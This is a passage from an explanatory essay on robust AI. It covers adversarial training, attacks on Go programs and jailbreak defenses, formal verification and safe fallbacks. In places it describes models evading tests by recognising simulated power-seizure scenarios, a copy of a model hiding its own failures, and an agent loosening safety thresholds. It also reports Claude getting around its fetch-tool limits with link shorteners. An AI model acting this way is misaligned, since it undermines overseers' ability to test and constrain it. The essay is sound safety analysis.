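As before, the minimum is zero because the policy observes the level. If a mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to look for it. Nobody has to know the proxy, since the bound holds for every proxy.

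A corollary is that only policies that nearly minimize worst-case regret (minimax regret policies) are robust to every shift, though another training method might happen to find one.

The comparison between the theorems somewhat overstates the advantage of minimax regret, because the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter tolerance in the second theorem, where it limits the regret in every level instead of the average. Ordinary training would also work if it got close enough to the optimum. If a policy's average regret in training is $\delta$, its average regret in the distinguishing levels is at most $\delta/\alpha$. With one distinguishing level in 100,000, guaranteeing an average regret below 0.01 in those levels requires $\delta$ to be below one in ten million. If an adversary chooses such levels half the time, $\delta$ only has to be below 0.005. The adversary helps by making mistakes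 in otherwise rare levels add enough to the average regret for training to correct them.

If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a level whose regret is within $\eta$ of the maximum, the bound weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$. But if it misses the only level in which a policy fails completely, $\eta$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Hidden facts weaken the guarantee too. If the levels include the choice between two doors, where no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, a policy that needlessly loses 0.5 in an ordinary maze still counts as minimax. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that training can also stop improving the agent on other levels, because the adversary keeps choosing ones like the two doors, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The paper proposes a stricter objective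 that picks out the better minimax policies, and in its experiments an algorithm based on that objective kept learning.

### An adversary for the mouse

Researchers call this kind of training *unsupervised environment design*. To test it, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for the dish. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests, in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mice on distinguishing levels.

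Ordinary training drew levels at random. The simpler of two adversaries kept a list of the levels with the highest estimated regret, but it could choose only from levels that random sampling had produced. The stronger adversary also made small random edits to the levels on its list, such as adding a wall, so it could make many similar levels from one rare level. In the main experiments, its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

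With ordinary training, the mouse went for the corner or the keys unless at least about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, ordinary training needed only about 1 percent. The adversaries usually did much better. In the corner game, every adversarial method produced a mouse that sought the cheese when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The stronger adversary, when given exact regrets, succeeded in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries failed unless their edits could create some.

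In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent misgeneralization than 200 million steps of most adversarial methods. The adversarial methods were also less affected by a bias toward the wrong goal. The mouse's observations repeated the dish's position six times but included the cheese's only once. With fewer repetitions, ordinary training misgeneralized less, while the adversarial methods did about equally well either way. This partly answers the complaint that Theorem 1 leaves out the biases of training, since an adversary can apparently overcome at least a mild one.

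Still, the adversarially trained mice weren't robust in every state. When the team put the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze, some mice reliably did badly at certain positions.

### Measuring regret without knowing the best result

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best achievable result, and anyone who could compute that for a real task might not need to train a system. It could be computed for the mazes. In the keys game, for example, a program checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could pick things up on each level. The more realistic version of the adversary replaced the best achievable result with the highest score the mouse had achieved on the level.

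With that estimate, the stronger adversary did worse in the keys game than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse almost never got a high score there by luck. Because its best score was low, the estimated regret for those levels was also low, and the adversary passed over the levels it should have chosen. The adversary could also edit levels, which made this worse because it filled its list with levels that only seemed to have high regret.

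This is a serious weakness for safety. The estimate works when the system sometimes does the right thing by accident, but when a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, the adversary has no better result to compare with. Looking for the lowest scores instead doesn't help. When Abdel Sadek's team tried it in the corner game, around 80 percent of the levels on the adversary's list were impossible to solve, and the mice didn't learn to do well even in ordinary mazes.

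Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing estimates of regret miss challenging levels, and more so as environments grow. Their new estimate outperformed the old ones, and combining it with a new way of generating levels gave the best results in the larger environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favors levels that the agent solves some of the time. This is sensible for teaching skills but seems bad for finding wrong goals, because a mouse that always runs to the corner never solves the levels that would correct it.

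### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the adversary has found a distinguishing situation, developers can train in it. This is trivial for a maze, but for an AI that might seize control of a power grid, developers face the same difficulty as testers. They also assume that the reward is correct in that situation, though they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

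A wrong reward could do more harm with an adversary than without one. The code checker loses reward whenever it reports a bug that the engineer missed, so an honest checker's measured regret is highest on code with such bugs. An adversary would fill the training data with that code, which might have been too rare to matter in ordinary training. Developers most need to trust the reward in unusual situations, because the adversary amplifies whatever the reward favors there, but these are also the situations in which they have checked it least.

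### The story filter

In 2022, Redwood Research used adversarial training to try to make a real system almost perfectly reliable (Ziegler, Nix et al., *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers started with a language model that continued short excerpts of fan fiction. They treated any continuation in which a character was injured as a catastrophe, and trained a classifier to filter these out. Human labelers could recognize an injury, so the reward was roughly right, and anyone could write a new test case.

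The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled snippets. Contractors then wrote injurious snippets that the classifier let through, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into thousands more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that lowered it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

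Failures became harder to find. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find one in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Failures that fooled the last classifier mostly fooled the earlier ones too, so retraining had apparently fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

On ordinary snippets, however, the training produced no measurable gain. Among 2,447 injurious snippets in a random sample, the first and last classifiers each missed two. The miss rate was low from the start because the team set a very strict threshold. That threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories.

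The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, and thought that retraining it much more often would have forced the contractors to find new ones. It also concluded that the task was a poor model of the real danger. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas a catastrophe such as hacking a data center takes skill, and a system with that skill could avoid causing one by not acting. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the result, but it also means that the project couldn't show whether adversarial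 training works on the failures that matter most.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go seems close to ideal for adversarial training. The rules determine who has won, so the reward is always correct, and a computer can set up any board position. Programs like KataGo, the strongest freely available one, learn by playing against themselves, so they already train against an opponent that looks for their mistakes. An idealized form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

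Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training and play it could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, but only when KataGo didn't search ahead. After the researchers blocked that strategy, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, using less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 72 percent even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. This adversary loses to amateurs, and human experts can copy its strategy.

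*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was made by KataGo's developer, who had started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program. The table gives the results for attacks that use rings. A search of 64 positions per move is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

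| Repaired program | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

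More search gave the programs some protection. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, the attacker in the first row won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The repairs also helped, and after nine rounds KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had trained against. But it had learned to handle those attackers' rings without learning about rings in general. The new attacks changed details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer agreed that the attacks on the nine-round program and the vision transformer belonged to the same family. One new attack was of a different kind. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

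These results are especially informative because two of the assumptions behind Theorem 2 hold in Go: developers can create every situation, and the reward is correct in all of them. The failures were in the search for attacks and in the program's ability to generalize from the attacks it had seen. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and that in the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defense. They suggest finding attacks with less computing, so that a program can train on many more of them, and training against a varied population of opponents. Either might work. Nine rounds against a strong attacker fell well short of producing a robust Go program, but the experiments don't show that one is impossible.

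### Training language models against each other

Researchers have since applied the same approach to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes an attacker model and a defender model that train against each other. The researchers then attacked the defender with established methods that adapt to their target. For two methods that write readable prompts, the success rate fell from 45.0 to 7.2 percent and from 48.8 to 10.0 percent. For a third, whose prompts don't have to make sense, it fell from 61.6 to 25.3 percent, slightly worse than the 23.4 percent that an earlier kind of adversarial training achieved.

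This is a larger improvement than Redwood's, and the attacks went beyond those the defender had trained on. It is still far from a guarantee, because at a success rate of 7.2 percent, someone with thirty harmful requests should expect about two to work. The improvement was also greatest for readable prompts, the main focus of the defense, much as KataGo did best against the rings it had trained on.

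A defense can also look stronger than it is when it is tested only against a standard attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defenses for reinforcement learning agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 percent of attackers against one defense had little overlap with the strongest 5 percent against another. A new defense may therefore hold up against last year's best attack only because that attack was tuned for other defenses. The repairs in Go also looked excellent until someone trained a new attacker.

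Random variety doesn't replace an adversary either. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies small games in which an adversary takes away some of a player's options. In a simplified form of poker, practice with randomly missing options improved the player's average result only from −2.45 to −1.82, and practice with a fixed collection of random restrictions didn't help at all. The adversary removed options when the player needed them most, which rarely happened in random practice.

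### Does stronger AI help the adversary as much?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if training on the worst cases depends on a strong adversary, progress in AI might solve the problem by itself. A more capable system could also be a better adversary, more able to find or construct rare situations with high regret. The example of Go offers some support, because the adversary didn't have to be nearly as good at the game as its victim. Developers may be able to find a superhuman system's weaknesses with a much weaker system.

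But the same fact helps attackers, who need only one weakness, while developers need to find every kind. Better average performance hasn't made systems robust so far, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, warns that worst-case performance may continue to lag. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that experiments with fixed amounts of computing can't settle which side will have the advantage, since more computing for the attack, the defense or the model itself could change the outcome drastically. Researchers would have to increase all three and see which side gains.

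When a system's adversary is a copy of itself, the two can share blind spots. KataGo played against itself for years of computing time without discovering the ring, probably because both players misjudged it in the same way. A copy of a language model may have the same problem, and if the model has a wrong goal and knows it, the copy may also have a reason not to search very hard for failures. Christiano's hopes rested on an overseer considerably smarter than the model in training, and he thought much of the pessimism about reliability came from imagining a model smarter than its overseer.

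A very capable system could also recognize the adversary's situations as artificial, as current models sometimes do with tests. The system needs to notice only one mistake in a situation, so equal progress on both sides may favor the system. If it recognizes that a chance to seize power is simulated and declines it, its measured regret is zero, and the adversary moves on to other situations.

Tseng and colleagues mention relaxed and latent adversarial training as ways to make the search for attacks easier, and these might also help here. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe a kind of situation without constructing an example. In latent adversarial training, it alters the network's internal activity directly, so it might make a model act as though a situation were real without building a convincing copy of it. However, some of the internal states it creates may never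 arise in practice, and training against those could make the system less capable without making it safer.

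## Whether any agent or proof could cover every environment

An adversary, however strong, looks for bad situations one at a time and may miss some. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover infinitely many cases at once, so several researchers have tried to work out what an agent would need to do well in every environment, and whether anyone could prove that a given system is safe in all of them.

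### What a robust agent has to know

A *causal model* describes how the parts of the world influence one another, so it can predict the effects of changing one part. A barometer's needle falls before rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. Someone who knows only that a falling needle and rain go together can't predict this. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects how well its decisions turn out.

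Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it carries an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. It decides without looking at any instruments, and it rains on 80 percent of days. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the agent that someone will force the day to be dry with a certain probability, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. An optimal agent stops carrying the umbrella once that probability passes 37.5 percent, because at that point the chance of rain is 0.8 × 0.625, or one half. The observer can calculate the 80 percent from this switching point. The observer can find causes in the same way. If the switching point moves when someone fixes the air pressure but not when someone fixes the barometer needle, then the pressure affects the rain and the needle doesn't.

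An agent with a regret of up to 0.04 might switch anywhere between 35 and 40 percent, so the observer could only conclude that the chance of rain is between about 77 and 83 percent. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret when it is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine its score, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. That assumption excludes most of what people fear from a superintelligence, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some other treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error,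 the doctor, or a medical AI in the same position, has to know how that treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

This also limits what training can achieve. When several causal models fit the same training data, as in the example of the two treatments, an agent with no other information can't be robust to every shift.

### Agents that pursue long plans

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the result to agents that act on their environment over many steps. They consider an agent that accepts goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can see how the agent responds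 to different goals can then estimate $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it chooses. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If a competent robot goes looking for the engineer, the repair probably has the lower chance of success. The researchers also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The models recovered from the agents' choices had a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

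The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 sub-goals with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when an action has a 50 percent chance of leading to some state. When the chance is one in a million, the error can be about 150 times the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The bound rules this out only for agents that can handle goals with more than two million sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn about unlikely transitions. An agent can therefore be very competent at carrying out long plans without knowing about a rare way they could end in disaster.

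Both theorems take the agent's goal as given, so they are about capability. A poisoner needs to know as much about how drugs affect the body as a doctor does. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal that depends on the variables in the model. Learning how the world works therefore makes an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has, whether that is the intended goal or a proxy.

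### Two doors and no second chance

The theorem about long plans assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, called *ergodicity*. But real environments contain *traps*, states where no later action can recover what was lost.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a safe room, which is worth 1, and the right door kills the agent, which is worth 0. In the other world, the doors are the other way round. The two worlds look exactly alike until the agent goes through a door, and staying in the corridor is also worth 0. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that a policy goes left or right. Its regret is $1-p_L$ in the first world and $1-p_R$ in the second. Since the two probabilities add up to at most 1,

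$$(1-p_L)+(1-p_R)\ge 1,$$

and at least one of the two regrets must be one half or more. More doors make the problem worse. If there are ten doors and only one is safe, every policy has a regret of at least 0.9 in one of the ten possible worlds.

The agent that had to guess which door hid a prize faced the same odds only because it had a single try. If it could play 1,000 times with the prize in the same place, it would learn from a wrong first guess where the prize was and lose a thousandth of the total. An agent that opens a fatal door can't use anything it learns from the mistake.

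So no agent can be close to optimal in every environment if those environments include pairs like these. Avoiding catastrophe is easier. If the corridor is safe, an agent that stays there survives in both worlds, and if staying there is worth 0.9, its regret is only 0.1. But if the corridor is on fire, every policy has at least an even chance of dying in one of the two worlds. The agent then needs more information, which is one reason some designs let it ask a person who may know which door is safe.

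### Exploring until something goes wrong

A more modest hope is that an agent will eventually learn to act well, whatever mistakes it makes at first. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that such an agent is possible, at least if it looks only a limited distance ahead. The agent, called Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more.

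Optimality is judged only from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap where nothing earns any reward counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that something like this must happen to an agent like Inq if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under that condition, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

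The proof relies on the agent's inability to rule anything out. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to. Its experience always fits an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent jumps one more time, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in every environment a computer could simulate, including this one, so it eventually jumps again. The same reasoning applies to every other course of action. If an action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

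The theorem doesn't establish how soon the disaster will come, and it applies only to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. People don't test every poison on themselves, because others have told them what poison does, and a language model gets the same warnings from its training data. An agent can also weigh possible environments by how likely they are and decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. It then gives up the guarantee of eventually acting optimally in every environment, a tradeoff Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable. Inherited knowledge is least useful for things nobody has tried, such as new technologies, and a superintelligence might deal with many of those.

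### Can anyone decide whether a program is safe?

Even if no agent can learn to do well everywhere, people might still be able to examine a finished program and decide whether it is safe. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes the theorem in its survey of such limits.

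No safety checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send the command to open a dam's floodgates. For any program, we can write a new one that first runs the original in isolation, where it can't reach the gates, and then opens them. The new program opens the gates exactly when the original stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible.

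Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer about every program. A method may still work if it sometimes answers "don't know", and people can still prove that a particular program is safe. Suppose that all of an AI's commands go through a short filter that deletes any command to open the floodgates. Anyone who reads the filter can prove that the system never sends that command, even if the AI itself is too complicated to analyze. In a reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who advocates safety proofs for AI, likewise argues that engineers don't need to verify software in general because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

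Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results like Rice's theorem rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. That is correct for a method that must work on any program, but too broad if it also covers programs designed around a proof. Today's neural networks weren't designed that way, and for them size is probably a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check all its possible configurations, but even 300 bits have more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

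### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such proofs. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. When a full proof is infeasible, the verifier may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

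For example, suppose an AI decides when to open the drain of a water tank, and the specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 liters. According to the world model, between 0 and 5 liters flow in each minute, and an open drain removes 10. Engineers add an override that opens the drain whenever the level is above 95, whatever the AI decides. If the level is at most 95, it can't rise above 100 in the next minute. If it is between 95 and 100, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 5 liters. So if the level starts at 100 or below, it is still there a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. Computer scientists call a property that is preserved in this way an *invariant*.

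This short proof covers every possible sequence of inflows and every decision the AI could make, including combinations that would never appear in a test. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar result for a neural network that had learned to add numbers. A program extracted the network's algorithm and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and addition, unlike most tasks, has an exact definition of success.

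Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof, as long as people trust the checker.

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. The highest rank goes to a guarantee that needs no world model because it holds in all possible worlds. The floodgate filter meets this standard, since the proof concerns only which commands leave the system. The proof about the tank doesn't, because whether the tank overflows also depends on how much water flows in. Without a world model, engineers can prove things about what a system outputs but not about what happens as a result. This is a severe restriction because most catastrophes are consequences of an output, and those consequences vary between worlds. For example, a command to open the floodgates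 might save a town in one world but flood it in another.

A world model can give a range instead of an exact prediction. The tank's model does this for the inflow, and the proof holds for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing a set of things they might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A wider set is more likely to include what people actually do, but it makes the proof harder to find, and for some sets no proof exists. For example, if the tank's inflow could reach 20 liters a minute, the override couldn't prevent an overflow.

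### A proof about the model

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the physical world. If a storm sends 12 liters into the tank in one minute, the level can jump from 95 to 107. If the level sensor sticks at 50, the override never opens the drain. In both cases, the proof would still be mathematically correct. The specification could also be incomplete. It doesn't forbid an empty tank, so the AI could leave the drain open all day without violating it.

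Dickson's real example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain bugs wouldn't make its software fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

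Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are far harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of a body as its starting point. People would also need to know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors.

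A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he is attacking a much more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple's team makes for the near term. Nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesizer will refuse to make certain known pathogens. That seems right, and the approach is the same as with the floodgate filter, since the machine can compare an order with a list. But the guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list, and a superintelligence that wanted to do harm would look for one that isn't on it.

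Even a world made only of software can be too complicated to specify. Another commenter in the discussion with Omohundro asks how anyone could prove that a program will never set off an unknown bug in some database on the internet through a series of ordinary requests. Programmers can prove that a program does what they want, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe every way anything else could be harmed.

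Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For a system that takes one step a second, with $\epsilon$ at one in a million, this comes to 92 percent after a day and 55 percent after a week. Useful guarantees over long periods therefore require extremely accurate models. If $\epsilon$ is estimated from observation, showing with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in a million steps takes about three million steps without an error, and the result has the same limits as any other test. Proof therefore doesn't remove the need to test the world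 model.

They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to take control must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires that accurate models of the world exist. The theorems about causal models support this to some extent, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a capable agent's world model and using it to check the agent's plans. However, an agent needs a good model only of what its own plans involve, while a verifier needs to know every way those plans could go wrong. The extracted model is guaranteed to be accurate about common events, but safety depends more on rare ones.

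Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The tank's engineers know they are assuming an inflow of at most 5 liters, so they can install a meter that sounds an alarm at 6. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, with a backup system that takes over when the world stops matching the model. A developer who has only tested a system may not know which assumptions its safety depends on.

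### Now that AI can write the proofs

Dalrymple later led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

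AI progressed faster than the organizers had expected, which changed the program in two ways. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says Dalrymple canceled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for modeling and proof because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for writing and checking proofs. The program also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

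One of the program's ideas is a verified firewall for the internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now depend on. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, is a good precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But such proofs used to take a lot of expert work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software.

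AI is removing much of the effort of writing proofs. In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since far exceeded that level. Proofs are also useful for training AI. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass tests by exploiting the gaps between them.

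An AI can still pass the checker with a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the same AI writes the tank's world model, its specification and the proof, it could understate the inflow or leave out the rule about an empty tank, and the proof would still pass. Dickson predicted that AI would help much more with proving than with modeling and specification. In describing the program, Ammann largely agrees, and expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review carefully. The program is therefore funding tools that help reviewers find hidden assumptions and cases the specification has missed.

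The program's new aims are more achievable than the old ones, but further from a guarantee about a superintelligence. A verified firewall protects a power grid from an AI that attacks it over the network, but does not change the goals of the AI that runs the grid. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Omohundro says his purpose is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. When a commenter pointed out that an unaligned AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term designs would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the risk to be highest before then.

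## Stopping, asking and staying close to known behavior

A system that can't act well in every state may still be safe in every state if it does something harmless wherever it isn't known to act well. For example, a surgical robot that finds unfamiliar anatomy can hold still and call a surgeon. Researchers call a safe default like this a *fallback*. An AI that uses one can pass the Omni Test if it correctly judges whether conditions are familiar and the fallback does no harm. Meeting these two conditions is easier than acting well everywhere, but the judgment and the fallback still have to work in unforeseen states.

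### Noticing, stopping and starting again

Automated vehicles already work this way. Their engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, for example on certain streets, below a certain speed and in dry weather. When conditions fall outside those limits, the vehicle asks a person to take over or brings itself to a safe stop. In the requirement's notation, the engineers have made the set $\mathcal{L}$ smaller and added a fallback for everything outside it.

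First, the system can fail to notice the change. A check on single readings, for instance, wouldn't catch the jammed wind gauge.

A fallback that is usually sensible, such as pulling out of traffic after a collision, can also be the wrong one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car struck her and stopped. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

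Finally, either a person or the system itself has to decide when the system can restart. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 99 percent of those but also 1 percent of the ordinary ones. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false, and a person who has to approve every restart will probably stop checking carefully. A system that restarts by itself may do so too early, because the warning sign can disappear while its cause remains.

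Limits on operating conditions work for cars because instruments can measure speed, rain and position. For a general-purpose AI, the condition that matters might be whether it has a real chance to seize control, and no instrument measures that. Developers can still limit which tools, accounts and servers a system can reach. Where they apply, such limits are probably the most dependable kind of caution, because an ordinary program can enforce them. They can still fail, as when Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits on its page-fetching tool.

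### Permitted plans and permitted powers

An agent that may do anything except explicitly forbidden plans will tend to find the plans that nobody thought to forbid. Under *conservative planning*, people instead approve certain kinds of plan, the agent generalizes narrowly from them, and everything else is off limits until someone approves it. If the coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software were approved only to fix bugs and speed up slow code, it couldn't loosen the safety thresholds or alter the simulator, even if nobody had foreseen that it might try. As the agent becomes more capable, it can find more plans, but the set it may carry out stays the same.

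Deciding what counts as the same kind of plan is difficult. Raising a safety threshold means changing one number in a settings file, which looks a lot like many harmless fixes. A rule broad enough to allow all those fixes also allows the threshold change, while a narrower rule blocks useful work. An agent that learns the rule from examples can misgeneralize it, just as it can misgeneralize a goal. An approved plan can also become dangerous when circumstances change. For example, restoring power to a line is routine unless a technician is working on it.

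The same idea applies to capabilities. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI pause until people have vetted any new ability. This is easiest when gains come in obvious steps, such as a new tool or another round of training. Slow growth is harder to catch. An AI that improves by 1 percent a week barely changes from one week to the next but is 68 percent better after a year, so the check has to compare it with the last version that people vetted. An AI can also gain an ability without any change to its skills. If it learns of a flaw in a bank's software, for example, it has to recognize that this knowledge gives it a new power.

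### Asking a mentor

A suspended system does no work, so many designs have it ask for help instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention asking for help as an option when developers have no distinguishing situations to train on before deployment, so an adversary cannot find any.

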